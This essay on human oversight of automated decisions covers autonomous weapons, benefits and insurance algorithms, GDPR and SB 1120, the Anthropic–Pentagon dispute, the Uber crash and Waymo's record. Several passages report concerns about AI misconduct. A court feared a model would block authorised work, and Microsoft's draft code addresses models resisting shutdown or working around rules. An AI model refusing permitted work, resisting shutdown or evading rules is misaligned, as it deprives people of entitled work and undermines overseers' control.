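Another reply is that the problem of many hands already produces such cases without machines. Matthias himself notes that society spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that respect for the enemy requires an individual to be responsible for every person killed in war. They think a weapon should be judged mainly by whether it redistributes risk fairly, for instance between soldiers and nearby civilians. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* likewise concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

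Sparrow can partly answer this, because he accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. In civilian life too, software could make it routine, rather than occasional, for nobody to be responsible. A caseworker who misunderstands fluctuating illnesses affects one caseload, but a tool with the same fault affects every applicant with such an illness.

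The replies are convincing if somebody decided to launch the system knowingly and on good evidence. In that case, the responsibility argument does not require a person to approve each output. If nobody did, a caseworker at the end of the process is a poor substitute. Sparrow saw this problem too, and doubted whether a pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe would be responsible for a strike based on false information. The next section considers how often people in that position are blamed.

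### Control that people exercise in advance

Diplomats and campaigners often say that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define this control for weapons and other autonomous systems. They propose two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies. It relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised soldiers by something equally irrelevant would fail the tracking condition, even if it had hit only soldiers so far.

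Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. That understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

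People can satisfy both conditions before the system runs. A navy might use an automatic gun to shoot down missiles. Its officers confine the gun to an area of sea closed to civilian traffic, switch it on for six hours, and set it to fire only at objects that fly faster than any airliner. The few things the gun can detect there are the things that matter morally, so it tracks the officers' reasons. If the officer who authorised it has studied the test results, knows how it fails and expects to answer for it, the gun's actions also trace to a person, even though nobody approves each shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists could stay under meaningful control if it had its own lane.

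Peter Asaro argues that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they send the weapon out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the two conditions to assess this disagreement. They agree with Roorda that control does not require anyone to be close to the attack in time or space. But they doubt that the procedures of 2018 would ensure control, because a general would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon was, whether it could comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether staff could switch it off in time. They also think that the robots of 2018 could not track the reasons that matter on a crowded and changing battlefield.

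In one of their examples, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept responsibility for using the weapon but overestimate what it can do. The tracing condition fails because no single person both has the necessary knowledge and has accepted responsibility. A senior official who signs for a benefits tool based on a two-page summary could be in the same position as those commanders.

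Meaningful control does not make a system good either. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions and still be plainly guilty. Meeting both conditions also does not resolve the argument from dignity. The woman who applied for the disability benefit could learn exactly who had authorised the tool and still complain that nobody had considered her case.

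### Whether people have a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four possible grounds: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to third parties. He finds that none of them justifies a general right.

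Supporters of a right to a human decision often compare software with an ideal official. Real officials may decide from the papers alone, give standard reasons and generalise about people whose files look similar. The woman with the fluctuating illness might get a caseworker who has 40 files to finish that day and thinks most such claimants exaggerate.

Huq proposes a right, which courts could enforce, to a well-calibrated machine decision. A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, if it gives each of 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of being eligible, about 800 of them are. This right would suit an applicant who mainly wants the correct answer, and her lawyer could test whether the tool is well calibrated.

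However, calibration is measured across groups. If a well-calibrated tool gives 1,000 applicants each a 10% chance of being eligible, about 100 of them are eligible, and a department that refused all 1,000 would wrong those 100 without any fault in the tool. A caseworker could help them only by telling them apart from the other 900, and a later section examines how well reviewers do that. Huq's argument is therefore stronger against a right to have a human make every decision than against a right to human review when an applicant can point to something the tool missed.

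### Two laws that require a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, contains a limited version of the right. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, software may decide first, but the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention on request, give their point of view and contest the decision.

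The word "solely" lets organisations try to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

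The judges were worried about a gap in the woman's protection. If the court had treated only the lender as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring under the rules for automated decisions, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. The test is now how much the score influences the result in practice. The court did not say how much influence is too much, so it is unclear whether a bank whose staff depart from the score in 15% of cases draws on it strongly.

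California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, a law known as SB 1120 has barred insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care because it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

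Unlike Article 22, the Californian law specifies who must decide and what they must consider, and it applies whether or not the patient asks. It also restricts refusals by software but does not place the same ban on approvals. This distinction fits the arguments from dignity and reversibility, since a patient wrongly approved by software is unlikely to feel wronged and still gets the treatment. Canada's immigration department voluntarily made the same distinction by building study-permit software that could never refuse anyone.

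The weak point is how much attention each patient gets. The law sets no minimum time for a review, so a doctor who spent one minute on each case could sign 400 denials in less than seven hours. An inspector could see this only if the insurer recorded the review times, and might then conclude that the doctor had not considered any patient's circumstances.

### Weapons

Weapons are the hardest case for everyone in this debate because a mistake can kill, the victim cannot appeal, and an incoming missile may leave no time for a human decision. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself. Whoever activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

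The argument from dignity also has the most force here, although Sparrow, in the later article *Robots and respect*, found it less secure than many critics of these weapons assume. He argues that its strongest form works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the weapon is only an officer's means of killing, whether it shows disrespect depends largely on social convention. Sparrow thinks this is still enough to justify a ban. A reply, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ morally from accepted ones in the respect they show. A soldier killed in an artillery barrage also dies without anyone having considered him as an individual. The benefits tool raises the same issue, because an applicant may feel that a machine judged her, while the department believes it applied its own rules through a machine.

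The US Department of Defense relies mainly on decisions made in advance. Its Directive 3000.09, as updated in January 2023, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. They consider whether the design would keep attacks within the time and area the commander intended, what could happen if the weapon failed, and how the department will test it. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary in charge of acquisition. By then the department must have evidence from realistic tests, as well as training and procedures for the operators. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

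The directive's approval requirement comes close to what supporters of a named decision-maker want, although three officials must sign instead of one. The directive exempts some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. In cases of urgent military need, when officials are most likely to want to skip the senior reviews, the deputy secretary of defense can waive them, but not the legal review.

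The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains that such judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. An officer could therefore send a weapon to search an area for several hours without approving any particular strike. Roorda could accept that if the officer had planned the mission properly, but Asaro could not. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, so the same phrase could justify close supervision of one weapon and almost none of another.

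Most governments want international rules on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draw up an instrument on these weapons within two years. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. Government experts will draft the text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

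The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding agreement. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots makes similar demands and would also prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Before the conference, the coalition, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that these weapons could erode accountability for unlawful killings. Even these proposals might allow the navy's automatic gun, which fires at missiles over an empty sea. Both groups insist most firmly on a human decision when the target is a person.

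### When a developer refuses a military use

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive based the objection to autonomous weapons on reliability. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that the frontier models of the time were not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails did not exist.

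Anthropic was therefore judging risk as a provider, and did not claim that a machine must never decide to kill. Amodei also accepted that military decisions belong to the department. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the department held that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. This position has some merit, since elected leaders answer to voters for a war and Anthropic's executives do not. But a supplier that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has a good reason not to sell it for that use, and the department could have bought from someone else.

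The department instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and said the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August, she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

On 25 September, a different court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block work that the department considered necessary and authorised by contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that only its conduct mattered. The ruling lets the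 department stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at hostile foreign actors (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). If the September ruling stands, a developer that sells to the US military could lose far more than its contract by insisting that the contract require a human decision.

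OpenAI has nevertheless kept similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under principles the company published in July, its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. The limit on automated decisions comes closest to requiring a person to make each consequential decision, because it covers more than weapons, but its scope depends largely on what OpenAI and the department count as high-stakes.

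Microsoft is trying to build a preference for human control into its models. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Accepting shutdown serves reversibility, since a person who notices an error can stop the model. But it doesn't require a person's approval before the model acts, which is what people who want a human decision in every serious case are asking for.

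## The view that human review gives false assurance and misplaces blame

Requiring a person to decide each serious case protects people only if that person can tell when the software is wrong. Critics of human review think reviewers often cannot. In their view, the requirement then does harm because it makes a bad system look safe and leaves the reviewer with the blame when the system fails.

### Forty-one policies that rely on the same assumption

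Ben Green gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), published in a law journal in 2022. He collected laws, bills, official guidance, and documents about two controversial uses of software in the United States: scoring criminal defendants by risk, and screening reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He found 41 policies on how people should use or oversee government algorithms.

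The policies take three approaches. Some restrict decisions based solely on software, as Article 22 of the EU's data protection law does. Others allow the software as long as officials are free to disregard it. A third group requires "meaningful" human input, for example from an official who understands the system and has the authority to overrule it.

All three assume that people can notice a system's errors and know when to override it. Green concluded from the research available at the time that people mostly cannot, and that training and explanations do not reliably help. A later section examines the experiments.

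Green then argues that a safeguard that doesn't work can still make a system acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges could disagree with the score. Similarly, a department earns points on Canada's questionnaire for letting officials override its software, whether or not they ever do so correctly. Green adds that human review shifts responsibility from the agency and its supplier to the official who handles the case.

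Ben Green's "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" proposes a two-stage procedure before an agency adopts an algorithm. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for that kind of decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. Second, the public must be able to review that justification, and the agency needs democratic approval to go ahead.

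For the Canadian benefits-screening tool, Green's proposal would be stricter than the existing directive, which doesn't require evidence that the officials making the final decisions catch wrongful refusals. The department might run the tool on old claims whose correct outcome it knows, have officials review the results in the time they would have in practice, and count the errors they miss. If they missed most of them, the department could not cite their review as a reason to launch the tool.

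Green is therefore criticising the review of outputs, and his remedy sets stricter requirements for the decision to launch. He puts the burden on the agency rather than on a named person, but an official could sign the agency's justification and answer for it. The main objection, as with requiring a signature, is that claims officers working without software also make mistakes, and these continue while the launch is delayed. A fair test would be whether the tool and its reviewers together do better than the existing process. That is easier to show than that the reviewers catch nearly everything.

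### The nearest person absorbs the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of a complicated automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator, such as a reviewer, may absorb the blame and so protect the technology, even if that person had little control over what it did. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, whom American regulations make responsible for the whole flight even though software controls the aircraft for most of it.

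The best-known test of the idea came on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety operator, employed to watch the road and take over if necessary. John Naughton's *This morning's Observer column* puts her in the same position as the pilots and nuclear plant operators in Elish's examples.

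Prosecutors' decisions support that reading. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found many problems at Uber. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because the designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and programmed its own system to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. A few months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to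 one, and managers rarely checked the recordings of operators at the wheel.

But the board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had brakes and a steering wheel, so she had more control than the pure form of Elish's concept allows.

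The concept fits the consequences of the crash better than it fits how much control she had. A court punished the person who stopped watching, while no executive faced charges for deciding that one person could watch the same roads for hours with the emergency braking switched off. Uber also faced consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family, stopped testing in Arizona, returned to using two operators and sold its self-driving division in 2020. Investigators mostly criticized choices the company had made before the car set out that night.

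### An insurer's doctors and an algorithm's prediction

Vasquez could have braked. In a Minnesota lawsuit, by contrast, the parties dispute whether the people in the process used their own judgement at all.

UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US public health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and where they will go next.

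The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care.

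UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. If they cannot tell whether a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors. These doctors make every refusal, applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, the company says, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set dates for checking whether the patient still needs to stay.

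The health news site STAT found more pressure than that description suggests. Its *Denied by AI* reported that naviHealth employees had to follow the predicted stays almost exactly or risk dismissal, and that the company's overall target was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days. For 1,000 patients with a predicted stay of 20 days each, 1% is 200 days. Twenty patients who each needed ten extra days would use up that allowance unless others left early.

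If that reporting is right, both accounts could be partly true. Only doctors would refuse care, but the target would give coordinators a reason to refer patients as their predicted time ran out. The tool would then influence which cases the doctors saw, and when, even if no doctor looked at the prediction. The doctors might still judge each case well.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. These figures do not show what caused the refusals. The insurer told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions, and Lokken's claim concerns the end of a stay rather than admission.

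The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint, which used the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed. People who appeal probably have the best cases, so that rate may not hold for all refusals. A federal inspector's report, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), found that across 19 insurers in June 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refused admissions, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals appealed. Out of 1,000 refusals, that is 171 reversals and nine that stood, while nobody re-examined the other 820. For refusals by naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97%. This is good evidence that the first review often fails, but it doesn't show whether software was the reason.

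The Senate staff also found an example of what Green describes, involving different software. In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a program that points reviewers to evidence in a patient's file. When members asked whether it could introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse on the case was responsible for verifying the evidence. They were also told that the program shortened each review by six to ten minutes. The committee approved it, relying on reviewers to correct the software while giving them less time to do so.

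No court has decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors' judgement. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because the insurer had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed the tool, how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The magistrate judge left the dispute over the tool's role for later. On 1 September, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), she gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, whose evidence will support a request to represent all affected members.

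The surviving claims suggest that a promise of human review can do more than give false assurance. The plaintiffs can sue because the insurer made that promise. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the promised review. If the insurer's documents had said that software would decide, these claims would probably have failed.

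### One reviewer with several jobs

Organisations also make review fail by giving one person incompatible jobs. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine jobs for a human in the loop. The person may be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or bear the liability. Other purposes are to slow the process down, help people deal with the system, preserve someone's employment, or simply show that a human took part. Lawmakers often require a human without specifying which of these jobs they want done.

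The different jobs a human reviewer may be given call for different working conditions. A care coordinator who is there to correct errors needs time and the freedom to depart from the predicted length of stay. If she is also supposed to keep stays close to the prediction, every correction that lengthens a stay counts against her. If she is there to bear the liability, the organisation needs only her signature and has little reason to pay for the time she would need to check the prediction properly.

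*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the person using an AI agent may have to prevent harm and authorise its actions, while the developer may also use that person's responses to train later models. A hurried click on "approve" could then let a bad action through and teach a later model that such actions are acceptable.

An organisation can divide oversight among several people. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an operator watches individual outputs, an expert reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors communication between the operators and the developers. This gives each person a job they can do, but it brings back the problem of many hands unless someone answers for the whole arrangement.

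### Making the organisation pay when review fails

If the reviewer should not take the blame, a contract could make the organisation pay instead. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large such a payment can be for a company that sells AI-assisted work backed by human experts. The model includes no penalties on individual reviewers, so it cannot show how severely to punish them.

Bauer starts from the problem that a customer cannot see whether the experts could really step in, and that their skills may fade while the AI is doing well. A company that has kept its experts capable could prove it by promising to pay heavily if the work fails. Suppose a failure costs the customer $100,000, and the customer can prove only half of all failures. The company would have to promise at least $200,000, or twice the loss, for the customer to break even on average. In general, the multiple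 has to be at least

1 / (θ₀(1 − ξκ)),

where θ₀ is the chance of proving a failure if the checking is independent. The term ξκ is the reduction in that chance when the checker and the producer rely on the same AI model and so make the same mistakes. With θ₀ at 0.8 and ξκ at 0.375, the chance of proof is 0.5 and the multiple is 2.

The courts may not enforce twice the loss. In England they enforce more than compensation only if the clause protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. In Bauer's model, that interest is the upkeep of human expertise. But companies keep up the expertise only if customers believe the promises, and customers believe them only if they expect the courts to enforce them. He writes this circle as

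D(m) = 1 + λF(m).

Here m is the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size would work, and λ is the most that courts will add to the actual loss. For England, Bauer sets λ at 3, meaning three times the loss. The enforced multiple then rises over time if people expect more than about 1.77 times the loss, and falls if they expect less. If they expect 2.5 times the loss, promises work in about 77% of cases, and the average enforced multiple rises to 3.3 and then to 4. If they expect 1.5 times the loss, promises work in about 1% of cases, and the multiple falls back to 1, which is plain compensation.

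A company also cannot credibly promise more than it and its insurers can pay. If insurers stop covering AI losses for long enough, the expected multiple can fall below the threshold and stay there even after coverage returns.

The mathematics is sound, and Bauer checked its core by computer, but the conclusion depends on assumptions about courts. He assumes that they will treat maintaining human expertise as a legitimate interest, though he knows of no court that has. He also assumes that a court enforces either the maximum or compensation alone, and that it enforces the maximum only where promises of that kind would work. He chose the numbers from legal sources and earlier modelling rather than estimating them from data. The practical damage may be small anyway, because the parties can make the payment one of the contract's main terms, which the English rule on penalties does not cover.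 Patients like Lokken do not negotiate their contracts, so someone else would have to do this for them.

### What a repaired review would have to prove

Defenders of human review acknowledge many of these failures but blame the way organisations design the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies. Reviewers should form their own view before they see the system's recommendation, and the system should show them a range instead of a single figure. Their workload should be manageable. They should give written reasons whether they agree or disagree with the system, so that agreeing is no longer the easy option, and someone should audit a sample of the cases where they agreed.

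Reviewers also need information the software lacks or may have misread, such as the patient's own account, and they need the authority to act on it without risking their jobs.

The most direct way to test human review is to plant errors. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and recording which screeners spot them. A benefits department could give its officials invented claims that the tool had wrongly refused, mixed in with their real cases. This would show how many errors the officials catch, as long as the invented claims looked real.

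Defenders of human review have to show how often reviewers wrongly overrule correct outputs, as well as how often they catch errors. Suppose the tool gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. If officials catch 80% of those errors, ten remain. If they also wrongly change 5% of the 950 correct results, they add about 48 errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 58. Review might still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are wrongful refusals and the ones they add are small overpayments, but the department would need to know both rates to decide.

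The test also has to reproduce the conditions officials will work under after launch. Officials who catch 80% of planted errors during a quiet pilot may catch far fewer when they have a backlog, so the department should keep planting errors once the tool is running. Even then, the results cover only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. The designers of Uber's car had not allowed for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, so they probably would not have thought to test for one.

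Good review may also use up most of the money the software was supposed to save. If officials need 20 minutes to judge a claim properly and the department can pay for only three, it should decide whether to launch the tool assuming that nobody will catch the tool's mistakes.

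## The view that people should step back where systems do better or act faster

In the last example, the officials' review raised the number of wrong results from 50 to about 58. Some people conclude that reviewers should be removed where a system does better without them. Keeping a reviewer for reassurance harms the applicants whose correct results the reviewer changes.

This argument from performance is strongest where mistakes injure people, because each month of insisting on human control then leads to injuries that a better system would have prevented. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled when to introduce self-driving cars. In the model, introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

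The argument from speed applies even if the system is no better than a person. Suppose an AI agent takes 3,000 actions an hour. If a person needs ten seconds to approve each action, approving an hour's work takes more than eight hours, so the organisation must employ nine approvers or slow the agent down. A single approver would have to approve an action every 1.2 seconds to keep up, which is too little time to judge anything.

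Both arguments are about individual decisions. Their proponents would remove human approval of those decisions, and sometimes human monitoring as well, but they generally leave the decision to deploy with people. Waymo says it judges whether a new version is safe enough before releasing it. Officials in Utah had to approve a pilot before a chatbot could renew prescriptions there, and in Britain a minister will decide which cars may drive themselves.

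### What Waymo's crash record measures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77). For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, it calculates a 95% reduction.

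Waymo counts every crash in which its car made contact and someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, using reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records from the areas where it operates, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It raises the human figure because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment makes the cars look better, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it.

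The company is assessing its own product, so outside research matters. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, their overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

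The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a little of the difference, because airbags in a Waymo car inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. Requiring a person behind the wheel might not help much. IIHS notes that the monotony of supervising a partly automated car wears down people's attention, as it may have done with Rafaela Vasquez in the Uber test car.

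There is a good case for people to step back with Waymo's cars on the streets where they have driven. That case does not extend to Waymo's competitors, because nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. American companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. A regulator that wanted to rely on performance could require mileage data as a condition of the permit.

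### Rare failures and the freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all California freeways.

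Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that this was the company's second freeway pause since it began offering the rides in 2025. The first came in May, after similar incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because they failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. The November incidents happened after it had made corrections. Waymo's cars can still use city streets, but the freeway ban will last until the company shows that they can cope with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

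Waymo's comparison and the one by IIHS both leave out freeways, so the ban does not contradict the 82% figure. But an injury rate can miss dangerous behaviour. The November incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would have added nothing to the injury figures even if those had covered freeways. The department acted on a pattern of dangerous behaviour before it had injured anyone.

Critics of the performance argument worry about this kind of failure, which is rare and could be severe. Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet that was no safer would have about a 7% chance of covering 271 million miles without a fatal crash. Even a record of no fatal crashes over that distance would therefore not quite meet the usual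 statistical standard.

A fault in shared software can also affect a whole fleet on the same day, whereas a bad driver has only one car. Such a fault is probably why three cars entered the same closure. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several had passed school buses that were letting children on or off.

This is a reason for someone to decide where the cars may go and to reconsider when the evidence changes, but not for a person to approve each turn of the wheel. California's department did reconsider, and withdrew permission for one type of road. Someone who trusts the crash figures could support the ban, since the cars' good record on city streets is weak evidence of how they will perform on a freeway at night with a lane closed.

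### Who answers for a driverless car in Britain

When no person is driving a vehicle, someone else has to answer for how it drives, and the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives that responsibility mainly to a company.

Under the Act, a car may drive itself only once the transport secretary is satisfied that it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally in specified places and conditions. A car travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a person to watch the road therefore fails the test, even if that person rarely has to act.

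Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for making sure the car continues to pass. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the car, the Act also provides for a licensed operator, responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way. The transport secretary can suspend an authorisation while investigating a suspected breach, and a single traffic offence by the car is enough to justify suspension.

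Some cars will still have a person in the driving seat who may have to take over. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, that person does not commit an offence because of how the car drives itself. This protection ends if the car asks them to take control and they do not do so within a set period. They also remain responsible for things such as being fit to drive.

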